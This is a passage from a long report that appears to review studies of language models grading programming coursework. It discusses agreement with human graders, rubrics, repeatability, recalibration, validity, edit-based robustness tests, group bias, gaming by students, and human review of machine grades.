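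The system also graded much more harshly than the tutors. Its published average was 59.95 across 79 submissions, and the tutors' was 80.53 across 184, but the regression line implies that the tutors' average for the smaller set was about 79. Qiu and colleagues suggest that tutors give credit for effort while the system applies the rubric more strictly. Some of the disagreement could also come from faulty file handling, because 41 of 120 submissions failed to get through the system, and in one sample comment it reported that the student's code was missing. Qiu and colleagues don't name the language model they used, which makes the result harder to apply elsewhere.

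Language models can give marks close to human marks without ranking the work as humans do, as a physics study shows. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five language models mark 55 scripts of short essays that five people had also marked. With no guidance, the models' combined mark was off by an average of 13.4 marks out of 100. Adding five scripts with their human marks to the prompt reduced the error to 3.2, less than half the average gap of 6.8 between two human markers, but the rank correlation with the human average was 0.03. The models had apparently learned the typical marks for the course without ordering the scripts any better.

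The human markers also ranked the essays inconsistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.05 between them. By the reasoning in Uto's work on essay scoring, even a perfect model could hardly have achieved a correlation above 0.4. The study therefore shows that models can have a very small error without any sign that they can judge the essays, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

### Where agreement has been high

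Besides its five-student homework comparison, *Beyond Unit Tests* covers 171 submissions that teaching staff had graded in earlier terms, from nine lab tests in a machine-learning course. The correlation between the scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the staff scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the lab. The average error ranged from about 4 to 20 per cent of the available points.

*Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) tested six openly available models on 92 class diagrams, which show the classes of a planned program and the links between them. Three teaching assistants split the grading, so each diagram had one human grade. Totals from the best model, GLM 4.7, had a correlation of 0.798 with the assistants' totals and were off by 3.22 points out of 40. Although a class diagram is a piece of design, the rubric mostly covers whether required parts are present, such as a class for a charging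 station. The models agreed with the assistants on 97.5 per cent of judgements about classes and 82.7 per cent of those about multiplicities, which state how many objects of one class can link to another.

The human grades were most consistent in a study of exam answers that were short Linux commands. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors each graded the same 1,200 answers, and their scores correlated at 0.949. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of four models, reached 0.888 against their consensus. That is high, but a perfect model could have reached about 0.99, so the gap is mostly due to the model's errors.

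Unlike a program's design, a command in these tasks usually either works or doesn't, and the instructors gave about three-quarters of the answers either full marks or zero. Agreement fell as the commands became more complex.

Agreement also depends on the range of work being graded. Yeadon and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 for plots that students and older AI models had produced with code. But human graders gave the students' work an average of 64.3 out of 70 and the AI-generated work 40.7. Given those averages, a grader who gave every student the same mark and every AI submission the same lower mark would correlate at roughly 0.77 with the human marks. An ordinary class may not contain two such different groups.

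The most direct test on programs with several human grades is Lewis and Chen's *How Effective Are LLM-Implemented Autograders for Programming Assignments Compared to Human Graders?* They used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a university to run itself, to grade programs from Menagerie, the King's College collection. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of program pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The model's tau with the four human graders was between 0.15 and 0.26. If there are no ties, that means it ordered 57 to 63 per cent of pairs the same way as a human grader, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The human graders' tau with one another ranged from 0.10 to 0.48.

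After Lewis and Chen converted the scores to letter grades, the model's tau rose to between 0.38 and 0.49, close to the range among the human graders. They also count 70 per cent of the model's scores as accurate because those scores fell between the lowest and highest human score, a standard that Messer and colleagues reject as too easy. The p-values imply a test set of about 45 programs, so small differences between the model and the human graders mean little.

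| Study | Model | Work graded | Human grades for each item | Result | Design compared separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and Roberts | BART, T5 | 2,404 C++ submissions, including training data | 1 | 56.1% same letter | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | Not named | 79 notebooks | Not stated | Correlation −0.18 | No |
| Lewis and Chen | LLaMA 3.1 8B | About 45 Java programs | 4 | Tau 0.15 to 0.26 | No |
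| *Beyond Unit Tests* | GPT-4.1 | 171 lab notebooks | 1 archived score | Correlation 0.73 to 0.98 | No |
| *Beyond Grading Accuracy* | GLM 4.7, the best of six | 92 class diagrams | 1 | Correlation 0.80 | No; mostly required parts |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of four | 1,200 Linux answers | 3 | Correlation 0.89 | No |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, the best of three | 1,400 plots in 100 submissions | 3 | Rank correlation 0.91 | No; quality of the plot |

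The last column matters because a total score can hide large errors in grading design. In one Mark My Works assignment, code quality was worth 15 points out of 100. Suppose a model matched the tutors exactly on the other 85 points and assigned the 15 at random. If scores on the two parts were unrelated and equally spread out relative to their maximums, the model's totals would still correlate with the tutors' at 0.97. The rubric published with *LLM-Based Rubric Grading for Programming Assignments* (2026) gives correctness alone 60 per cent of the weight.

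Totals also make a model look more accurate than it is on individual criteria. In the class-diagram study, most models did better on the total than on individual criteria because their errors partly cancelled over 40 items. Errors have much less chance to cancel in a single design grade.

### Ratings of readability

The closest evidence on design comes from research on readability, where people rate short pieces of code on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten language models score 656 such snippets, a benchmark they called CoReEval, under many prompts. With general prompts, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. An older model based on hand-made features reached 0.31 on Java.

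The language models were also more generous, rating 65 per cent of the snippets as readable, compared with 44 per cent for people. Ouédraogo and colleagues attribute this to a lenient default rather than true misalignment, but leniency alone can't explain the Python correlation.

These figures probably understate what a good model could do, because they pool results from all ten models, including six small enough to run locally. The larger models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The snippets were also not coursework, and some sets averaged only five lines.

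Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, take a different approach, using language models to measure the code and leaving the score to a linear regression with 11 features. Five of the features depend on surprisal, which is high when a language model would not have expected the next piece of code:

```
surprisal = -log2(probability of this token, given the code before it)
```

A token, which is a word or part of a word, has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the model gives it a probability of 1/1024. In Wang and Barr's example, a name that suited its context had fewer bits of surprisal than a vague or misleading one. The 2021 network had no feature that could distinguish between such names.

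Across six collections totaling 1,100 snippets, the regression's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, 0.09 higher than the strongest existing method in the comparison. Wang and Barr used all six collections to choose the features, so the figure may be somewhat too high. Still, it suggests that readability is more predictable than CoReEval implied. The regression also gives each feature a single visible weight.

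Readability is only part of design. The eight copied lines in the `calc` program would be very easy to predict from the eight before them, so a measure based on surprisal might even give the program a better score for the repetition.

### Rubrics, prompts and earlier conversations

In the Linux study, a detailed rubric raised all four models' agreement with human graders. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues' rubric listed accepted alternative solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each mistake. Agreement rose from 0.829 to 0.888 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 0.779 to 0.847 for GPT 5.2. With the rubric, the best and worst models differed by only 0.044, so adding the rubric improved agreement at least as much as choosing the best model.

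How the rubric is presented to the model also matters. *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) compares general rubrics with question-specific ones. According to Rainey and Roberts' summary of the paper, giving the model the whole rubric at once brought its grades closer to human grades than asking about one criterion at a time.

But a rubric can convey only the distinctions that someone has put into words. In the physics essays, a guide to the expected content did not improve the ranking, and it raised the average error of one model, Grok 4.1, from 9.6 to 14.5 marks. Design criteria such as "only a few" awkward segments resemble that guide more than a list of missing command options.

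A reference solution can make a model's grades less accurate. When Yeadon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 correct solutions to physics questions, its average error fell from 12.0 to 6.5 per cent of the available marks, but deliberately wrong solutions raised it to 24.9 per cent. On five questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that human graders had given full marks, because it didn't match the false solution. An instructor's sample program is unlikely to be wrong, but it is only one of many good designs, and a model might mark down students who divided their programs differently.

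In *Beyond Unit Tests*, a language model writes the rubric from a reference solution, then loosens any criterion tied too closely to that solution. Staff check the rubric, and the grading prompt omits the reference solution.

Prompts that name criteria can also improve a model's explanations more than its scores. *From Metrics to Models* (2026), a conference summary of CoReEval, reports that such prompts raised the share of explanations mentioning structure from 15 to 94 per cent for Java test code, but also made the scores more variable. A model told to consider structure will naturally mention it, so the increase doesn't show that the model judged structure well.

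*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) tested Grok and GPT on 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering course. When a model graded one submission after another in the same conversation, its standards drifted from those of the human experts. A student's grade could then depend on which submissions the model had graded earlier, so it seems safer to start a new conversation for each program.

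### Grading the same program again

The 2021 network always gives the same file the same grade, but a language model may not. *Beyond Unit Tests* measured this by grading the homework of 23 students five times with each of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Students with the same total all five times | Largest range for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
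| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |

The GPT-5 models were less repeatable than the GPT-4.1 models because of a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The course could set it to zero only for the GPT-4.1 models. Even at zero, GPT-4.1's totals varied for eight of the 23 students. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* describes its models' output as deterministic because it used the same setting, which may be too optimistic.

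Scores also vary when the task is only to rate readability. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), between 9.37 and 14.58 per cent of trials gave different scores when repeated.

Averaging several runs reduces this kind of noise, but it can't remove a mistake the model makes every time. Different models also often seem to make the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that simple combinations of Grok and GPT came no closer to human scores. On university physics exams, the average of five models had a rank correlation of 0.696 with human marks, compared with 0.690 for the best single model.

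### What recalibration can fix

If a model is consistently harsh, a course can correct its grades without changing the model. It needs a sample of programs with both human and model grades, from which it can fit a straight line:

```
corrected grade = human mean
                  + r × (human sd / model sd) × (model grade - model mean)

sd of the remaining errors = human sd × √(1 - r²)
```

Here `r` is the correlation between the two sets of grades and `sd` is a standard deviation. The correction removes any constant harshness or leniency from the grades and widens or narrows their spread. It can't change the order of the students unless `r` is negative, in which case it reverses the whole ranking. The remaining errors therefore depend on how well the model ranked the students before the correction.

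Two labs in *Beyond Unit Tests* show the difference. In the first, GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 26.3 points out of 130, but its correlation with staff scores was 0.93. In the second, it was off by 17.7 points out of 115, with a correlation of 0.75. If staff scores had a standard deviation of 25 points in both labs, the correction would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 9 points in the first and 17 in the second, so the lab with the larger original error would end up with more accurate grades.

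In Mark My Works, the system's grades correlated negatively with the tutors', so the straight line that best predicts the tutors' grades from the system's would give higher grades to students the system had marked lower. By the same formula, even that line's errors would have a standard deviation of about 12.7 points, compared with 12.9 for giving every student the tutors' average.

A correction that suits one model may not suit another. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* suggests adding 5 per cent to offset harsh grading. If that means 2 of the 40 points, it is nearly right for GLM 4.7, whose reported bias works out at 1.8 points. Adding 2 points would still leave Qwen3-80B's grades too low, since it was harsh by about 3.5 points, and would make Gemma3-27b's too high, since it was harsh by only 0.3. GPT-4.1's error also varied a lot between labs. A course would therefore need to refit the correction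 for each assignment and whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested here, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT 5.2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM 4.7, LLaMA 3.1 8B, and the even older BART and T5. Wang and Barr's comparison includes the much more recent GPT-6.1 Sol, but it covers readability, not graded coursework.

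A low score for LLaMA 3.1 8B is weak evidence of how well a current model would grade. Newer models will probably misread fewer programs and follow long rubrics better, but their grades won't necessarily be more repeatable, as the GPT-5 results show.

Menagerie has separate grades for elegance and readability, so it could be used to test models directly on design, but Lewis and Chen reported only an overall score. The correlations in such a test would probably be modest. If one person's elegance grades have a reliability of about 0.10, even a perfect model would correlate with the average of four graders at only about 0.55.

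## Testing whether the grade depends on the design of the program

A model can match instructors' grades for the wrong reasons, and measuring agreement on ordinary student work won't show whether it does. To find out what the model's grade depends on, someone has to change a program and have the model grade it again.

### Validity as an argument

In educational testing, validity is a property of how a grade is interpreted and used, not of the model that produced it. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument made of a chain of claims that leads from a student's work to a decision, and each claim needs its own evidence. For a design grade, the claims might be that the grade follows the rubric, that another qualified grader would give about the same grade, that programs with higher grades are easier to read and change, and that the grade is good enough to count for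 a fifth of the assignment. Agreement with past grades supports the first claim if the past graders followed the rubric, but it isn't evidence that programs with higher grades are easier to read and change.

The main professional guidance in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It recognises five kinds of evidence, which translate to program design roughly as follows:

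| Kind of evidence | Question about a machine's design grade |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the features, or the prompt, cover everything in the rubric? |
| Response processes | Which properties of a program change the grade? |
| Internal structure | Do grades for naming, structure and so on relate to each other as the rubric implies? |
| Relations to other measures | Do people find highly graded programs easier to modify? |
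| Consequences | What do students learn to do because of the grade, and does it disadvantage any group? |

In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to machine scoring. They describe a "chain of evidence" from a trained model's scores back to the human ratings it was trained on, so a course has to defend those ratings before it can defend the model. A general language model not trained on the ratings lacks that link, so they ask for more evidence, including records of how the developer chose the prompt, repeated scoring of the same work, and expert review of the model's stated reasons.

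Williamson, in the working paper for Ofqual, concludes that agreement with human marks alone is not enough to establish validity. The evidence needed depends on whether the developer wants the model to predict human marks, complement them, improve on them, or replicate human marking "including its flaws". Higher stakes also require more evidence, so a model that picks out programs for a second look needs less than one that awards the marks by itself, a use Ofqual doesn't allow in the qualifications it regulates.

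### The case for reproducing the instructor

One could reply that this is too much to require of a course grade. No instrument measures design independently of people's opinions, and a department that lets an instructor grade 90 programs by hand has already accepted that instructor's judgement as the standard. On this view, a model that reproduces the judgement is good enough. It may even be fairer than human grading, because a student's grade no longer depends on which assistant read the program or how tired that assistant was.

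There is good evidence for the part about fairness. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied a practical computer vision exam on which two people independently graded each of 570 students. The two grades differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, but this average ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 across the ten pairs of graders, so it mattered which pair a student got. The best model, Google's gemini-3-flash-preview, differed from the pair's average by only 1.64 points. This comparison favors the model, because averaging two graders removes some of their error, but the model also did better than a human grader in a paired test designed to account for that.

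Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, make a similar case for children's writing. They run assessments at No More Marking, a company that uses AI judges, so they have an interest in the answer. Two people agree about 85 per cent of the time on which of two pieces is better, and the company's AI judges agree with people 82 to 83 per cent of the time. Christodoulou read the largest disagreements and found that most came from human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting.

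Applying one standard to everyone helps only if the standard is right, though, and a small change to the prompt can change the standard. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble telling the models to be harsh and to withhold partial credit from code that did not run. The preamble raised the average error of 14 of 17 openly available models to at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was less affected, but its average error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points.

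An instructor's past grades record decisions about particular programs, but the instructor's judgement extends to programs nobody has handed in yet. The argument also treats the two as if they were the same.

### Renaming everything in a program

Here is the better of the two quiz programs again, with nonsense in place of every name the student chose:

```python
QWERTYUIO = 50

def zxcvbnm(hgfds):
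    """Return the mean of a list of marks."""
    return sum(hgfds) / len(hgfds)

def poiuyt(lkjh, hgfds):
    """Print a student's average and whether it is a pass."""
    vbnm = zxcvbnm(hgfds)
    if vbnm >= QWERTYUIO:
        asdfgh = "pass"
    else:
        asdfgh = "fail"
    print(lkjh, round(vbnm, 1), asdfgh)

poiuyt("Ana", [62, 71, 58])
poiuyt("Ben", [45, 39, 51])
```

After the renaming, the program prints exactly what it did before. Each new name has as many letters as the old one, so the share of white space in the file is also the same. That share was the only one of the 33 features in Orr and Russell's 2021 model that renaming could affect. The networks therefore receive the same 33 numbers for both versions and must return the same grade, however much data they are trained on.

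An instructor would surely take marks off. The model's grade differs from that judgement on a point nearly every rubric includes, which is a problem even for someone who thinks a design grade is only the instructor's judgement.

The model could still match real grades well. Students who divide their work into sensible functions probably choose sensible names too, so the features indirectly reflect some of the quality of the naming. Few students submit a well-organised program full of gibberish, but milder cases are common enough, such as a tidy program whose variables are all called `x1`, `x2` and `x3`. That student would get a grade based on the naming habits of other students whose code has a similar structure. A course could deal with this by narrowing the claim, for example by using the model to grade only structure and having a person grade the names.

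### Paired edits

Renaming is one case of a more general test. Take a real program, make a single change, and grade both versions. If the change leaves the design alone, the grade should stay where it was. If the change damages the design, the grade should fall. Here are four edits to the original `report` program, with their effects on the 2021 features:

| Edit | Effect on the design | Grade should | Effect on the 33 features |
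|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all names with nonsense of equal length | Much worse | Fall | None |
| Put the `report` function above `average` | About the same | Stay the same | Average line of function definitions goes from 5 to 7.5, and of "if" statements from 10 to 6 |
| Add a function that nothing calls | Worse | Fall | Functions go from 2 to 3, and total lines rise |
| Change `>=` to `<=` | The same, though the results are now wrong | Stay the same | None |

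The 2021 model is bound to fail the renaming test and pass the last one. Its results on the other two depend on its weights, which Orr and Russell did not publish. If good programs in the training data had more functions than poor ones, adding a useless function might well raise the grade.

With paired edits, nobody has to know the right grade for either version, only which way the grade should move. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, use the method on class diagrams for this reason, since many different diagrams can fit the same description but making a given diagram worse is fairly easy. The test also needs fewer programs than an agreement study, because each program serves as its own comparison. If 20 programs get the same damaging edit and the grade falls for 15 and rises for five, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven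 only about 4 per cent of the time.

A language model can give the same program different grades on different runs, so the tester should also grade the unedited program several times and check whether the edit changes the grade by more than the grade varies between those runs.

Instructors can also disagree about whether an edit makes a design better or worse. Some would prefer a 15-line function split in two and others wouldn't, so that edit makes a poor test unless the course has a settled view. It helps to have instructors grade some of the pairs too, without telling them which version is the original. If their grades don't change either, the edit was probably too slight, or the course doesn't grade that property.

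### What edited essays revealed

The best-known such tests come from essay scoring. In 2020 Kabra and colleagues altered about 2,600 school essays and ran them through five scoring systems. They inserted song lyrics, false facts or repeated sentences, deleted the opening or the ending, shuffled the sentences, or broke the grammar, changing up to a quarter of an essay's length. They also asked 200 people to score some of the altered essays. Depending on the edit, 69 to 92 per cent of these people gave the altered version a lower score.

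EASE, a system that used hand-made features, gave a higher score to 82 per cent of the altered essays on average. LSTM-MoT, a neural network, raised the scores of only 7 per cent. Yet LSTM-MoT's published agreement with human graders was just 5.6 per cent better than EASE's, so anyone comparing the two by weighted kappa would have thought them fairly similar.

Kabra and colleagues also submitted gibberish essays that a program had generated from a few keywords. A system based on the language model BERT gave them an average of 10.8 on a scale from 2 to 12. Retraining on altered essays helped only slightly. All five systems are far behind current language models, so the figures are out of date, but newer models can also agree with human graders without grading sensibly.

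### What edited code has revealed

*Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* is the closest test to the renaming example. It replaced the variable and method names in 12 Java classes with names of vegetables and spices, and had nine language models score the readability of each version ten times. SonarQube, a widely used tool that checks code against fixed rules, registered no change. The score from an older, feature-based readability model changed by less than 3 per cent for ten of the 12 classes, partly because one of its features checks whether names contain dictionary words, and names like "potato" pass that check.

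Language models did much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its score for every class, by between 20 and 78 per cent, while GPT-4o lowered nine scores and left three unchanged. So a current language model would probably pass the renaming test that the 2021 model must fail. But the size of the reductions varied. For one class, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its score by 78 per cent and GPT-4o by 28 per cent, and there are no human scores for the edited classes to show which reduction was more accurate.

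Absurd names changed the language models' scores a lot, but other edits had less effect. Removing all the comments left most scores unchanged, which may be reasonable if the code was clear without them. Fixing the faults that SonarQube had flagged, the kind of modest repair a student might make after feedback, also changed little, and clear drops in score (nine) outnumbered clear gains (five).

Edits that make a program's design worse can also make a model judge it more favourably. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether programs were correct, then made changes that did not affect correctness. Gemini 2.0 Flash rightly rejected 63.5 per cent of faulty Python programs. It rejected only 51.8 per cent after Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters, and 47 per cent when they instead added eight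 unused functions. Both edits make the design worse, yet the model also accepted more of the correct programs after each one, so it had become more lenient. Moon and colleagues did not ask for design grades, and the models are about two years old, but the result is a good reason to include long meaningless names and dead code among a course's own edits.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how they respond to edits, as the essay scorers did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether programming-contest entries would be accepted. They then compared the models' responses to single defects planted in accepted programs with their responses to harmless edits. Claude and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, scoring 0.70 and 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Claude scored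 higher at detecting the planted defects, with 0.84 to Gemini's 0.75.

These defects changed what the programs did. Delcourt and colleagues came closer to testing design by planting 11 kinds of defect in class diagrams, such as removing a necessary class or adding one from an unrelated subject. They tested three language models with two prompts each. Separately, two experts checked each of 428 criticisms the models had made of unaltered diagrams. The experts initially agreed on 65 per cent of them, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32. Even so, ranking the combinations of model and prompt by their results on the planted defects gave largely the same order as ranking them by the experts' final verdicts.

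The unaltered diagrams were also needed because a model that criticises everything will find every planted defect, so a test made up entirely of damaged programs would favour it. Only 64 per cent of the criticisms from the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were valid, as were 36 per cent of those from GPT-5 mini.

A single model can also be more sensitive to some faults than to others. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) reports that language models lowered their quality scores for damaged documentation but reacted too weakly to faults in the code. Such a grader could give a badly organised program a good grade because its comments are well written.

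None of these studies damaged the design of students' programs and compared the drop in a model's grade with the drop in an instructor's. For such a test, two instructors could divide 20 programs and their damaged versions so that neither grades both versions of the same program. At ten minutes each, the 40 gradings would take less than seven hours in total.

### Feedback from changing one number at a time

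Orr and Russell used a relative of the paired edit to generate comments for students, except that they edited the features and left the program alone. First they averaged the features of all the good programs in the training data, meaning those with a grade above 0.75. Then, for each student's program, they went through the features one by one:

```
for each feature i:
    replace x_i with its average among the good programs
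    predict the grade again, with all other features unchanged
    if the predicted grade rises:
        advise the student to move x_i towards that average
```

In the paper's example, a program has three functions, while good programs average five. If changing the count from three to five raises the predicted grade, the student gets the comment "increase the number of user defined functions". The method has the advantage of needing only graded programs, not examples of written feedback.

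This method changes one feature at a time, but features in real code change together. The `calc` program has 24 lines and one function of 18 lines. If its function count is changed to five and everything else stays fixed, the features describe a 24-line file with five functions that average 18 lines each, or 90 lines in total. No such program exists, and the networks never trained on anything like it, so there is little reason to trust their prediction. The comment to add functions may still be good advice, since `calc` does need splitting up, but a student could satisfy it by adding four functions that do nothing.

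Orr and Russell tried the comments in place of the instructors' usual feedback on the Rock-Paper-Scissors assignment. Students could revise their programs for extra credit, and 15 of the 73 enrolled did. The average design grade of their programs rose from 68.33 to 87.92 per cent. The reported p-value of 0.001 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 points for the gain. People, not the model, graded the revisions. The instructors also noticed fewer global variables and magic numbers.

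These 15 students probably did improve their programs. It is much less clear whether the comments were responsible, because the trial had no control group. Students who revise for extra credit would probably improve their work without any comments, or with the same one-page checklist for everyone. Orr and Russell point out that the volunteers may have been the students most willing or able to do better on a second attempt. They don't report that the instructors graded without knowing which version was the revision, and an instructor who expects an improvement may be more inclined to find one.

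Grading error could also account for a few points. If students with disappointing grades were more likely to volunteer, some of those grades were probably low by bad luck and would have risen if the same file had been graded again. If the class average was 78 and the reliability of the grades was 0.5, unchanged programs from this group would average about 73 the second time, a gain of nearly 5 points.

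A better trial would invite all students to revise their programs and randomly give each student either the model's comments or comments drawn at random from the same list. Instructors would then grade the old and new versions in mixed order. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would come from revising or from the list, not from the model's choice of comments. Even if the model's comments clearly helped more, that would support using the model for feedback more than for grading, because a comment can help a student even when the predicted grade is off by 20 points.

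### Bias that a model learns from its graders

A model that has picked up an instructor's habit of taking off points for blank lines can put a whole group of students at a disadvantage. Suppose students who learned to program at a particular school leave a lot of blank lines. The model will give them lower grades without having any information about where they went to school. If the average penalty is five points, the results might look like this:

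| | Other students | Students from that school |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score for design | 75 | 75 |
| Average grade from the instructor | 75 | 70 |
| Average grade from the model | 75 | 70 |
| Average size of the gap between model and instructor | 6 | 6 |
| Average bias against the true score | 0 | −5 |

A developer would normally check the fourth row, which makes the model look fair. The model agrees with the instructor equally well for both groups because it has copied the instructor's penalty. Only the last row shows the harm, and calculating it requires true scores, which nobody has.

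Comparing errors across groups is still worthwhile, because it catches any bias that the model adds to the instructor's. Since the average size of the error hides its direction, the comparison should keep the sign:

```
signed error for a group = average of (model's grade - instructor's grade)
```

Casabianca and colleagues recommend a version of this check that divides the difference by the standard deviation of the grades, and a separate weighted kappa for each group. The check is worth running because, as Williamson notes, empirical studies have found that AI marking works better for some demographic groups than for others. A difference in average grades between groups proves little by itself, because the groups' programs may really differ.

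Small classes make this comparison imprecise. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, and 20 students in a class of 90 belong to the group in question, the difference between the groups' mean signed errors has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so a real disadvantage of five points could easily go unnoticed. Combining several years of grades would narrow the margin, provided the graders and the assignment had stayed much the same.

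To find a bias that the model shares with its graders, a course has to examine the human grades. Casabianca and colleagues suggest checking whether human graders agree with each other as much on each group's work as they do overall. This can expose careless grading of one group's work, but it will miss a bias the graders share, such as a dislike of blank lines. Paired edits are more useful for this. The course could run a sample of programs through an automatic formatter, which makes the spacing uniform, and have graders who haven't read the originals grade the results. If grades rise more for students from that school than for everyone else, their spacing had been lowering their grades.

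The course would still have to decide whether layout should affect the grade. Many rubrics include layout, and a file with six blank lines between statements is harder to read. It is fair to call the penalty bias if it exceeds what the rubric supports, or if students had no way of knowing about it.

A small benefit of the 2021 model is that it doesn't use the wording of names, so two otherwise identical programs get the same grade if one has names in Portuguese and the other has equally long names in English. A language model does process the wording, so a course with students from many countries could translate the names in a few programs and see whether the grades change.

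### Writing to please the grader

Students adapt to whoever grades them, and rubrics exist partly to encourage this. If the grade depends on design, adapting to it means writing better programs. But students can raise their grades without improving their programs if the grade depends on a feature that only tends to accompany good design, and as more of them do so, that feature becomes a weaker sign of good design. This can happen without any cheating, since a student who reads "increase the number of user defined functions" and adds some is following instructions.

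A test on past programs can't detect gaming, because students wrote those programs for human readers. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of an AI judge that rewards long-windedness, which teachers would eventually start to teach. Williamson lists gaming and a gradual narrowing of what the assessment covers among the possible harms of AI marking. If a model grades design, students could learn to produce the right number of short functions and stop thinking about what each one is for.

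Christodoulou reports trying repeatedly to think of a way to get an undeserved top mark from the company's AI judges, without finding one. That's mildly reassuring about those judges, but it was one person's informal attempt, and it concerned children's writing. In a large class, more people might try, and they would have more to gain from succeeding.

Before a model is used with students, its developers can test whether its grade rises after edits that increase a count without improving the program, such as adding a function that nothing calls. Once the model is in use, they can track how instructors grade the programs to which it gives the same grade. If programs the model grades at 80 averaged 80 from instructors in the first year of use but only 72 in the third, students may have learned what the model responds to. The instructors might also have become stricter, and checking this would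 require regrading a few of the first year's programs.

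## Human review of machine grades

A course can use a model whose grades are sometimes far off if reviewers catch the worst errors before students receive their grades. Whether reviewers catch these errors depends largely on which programs they read and whether they have already seen the model's grade.

In the working paper for Ofqual, Williamson sets out the gains and risks of several ways to combine human and AI marking. The table adapts that comparison to program design, adds the first and last rows, and orders the arrangements by how much influence the model has.

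| Arrangement | Gain | Risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives feedback but no grade | A bad comment can't directly lower a grade | Saves no grading time |
| The model checks human grades | Finds slips, and graders who need more training | A person still grades every program |
| A person and the model grade separately, and someone reviews disagreements | Avoids anchoring | Costs more than human grading alone; may flag some groups of students more often |
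| The model grades and a person reviews every grade | Produces data for improving the model | Saves no effort; reviewers may approve grades uncritically |
| The model grades and flagged programs go to people | Saves effort on the rest | Holds students to two slightly different standards; flags miss some errors |
| The model grades and a person checks a sample | Saves most of the effort | One unexplained bad grade may mean regrading everything |
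| The model grades alone | Cheapest and fastest | Errors surface only if a student complains |

In the first three arrangements a person still grades every program, so the benefit has to come from better grades or better feedback. Williamson considers quality checks a promising use of AI. If an assistant's grade is far from the model's, a second person can read the program, and an assistant whose grades often differ may need more training. Comparing grades can catch slips, but not a habit the model has learned from the same assistant, because their grades will agree.

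Instructors also have to decide how large a disagreement should trigger a review. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compared AI scores with official examiners' scores in a physics olympiad. The scores tracked each other closely, but in the first round the AI generally awarded more points. Suppose a model is 8 points too generous on average, and instructors review every gap of more than 15 points. They will review a program that the model grades 8 points more generously than usual, because the gap is 16 points. But they will miss one that it grades 20 points more harshly than usual, because the gap is only 12. Subtracting the model's average generosity from its grades before comparing them with the instructors' grades solves this problem.

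Williamson also considers dividing the criteria, for example by having the model grade structure and a person grade names. This risks crediting the same quality twice, for instance if a short, clearly named function earns points from the model for structure and from the person for readability.

Williamson's table lists reviewing every machine grade as having "no efficiency gain", although it sounds like the safest way to let a model grade first. An instructor who reads the whole program before approving a grade spends about as long as it would take to grade it. Only glancing at the program saves time but makes the instructor more likely to approve a wrong grade.

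### When the reviewer sees the model's grade first

Anchoring means being drawn towards a number one has already seen. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how teachers respond to a wrong grade when they believe it came from an AI. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10 and asked what score it deserved. The correct score was 8 for about half the teachers and 2 for the rest. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, so teachers could work out the score by counting. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested score came from either a colleague or an AI.

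The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the right one, on average:

| Suggested score of 5 | Colleague's label | AI label | Adjusted difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (right mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
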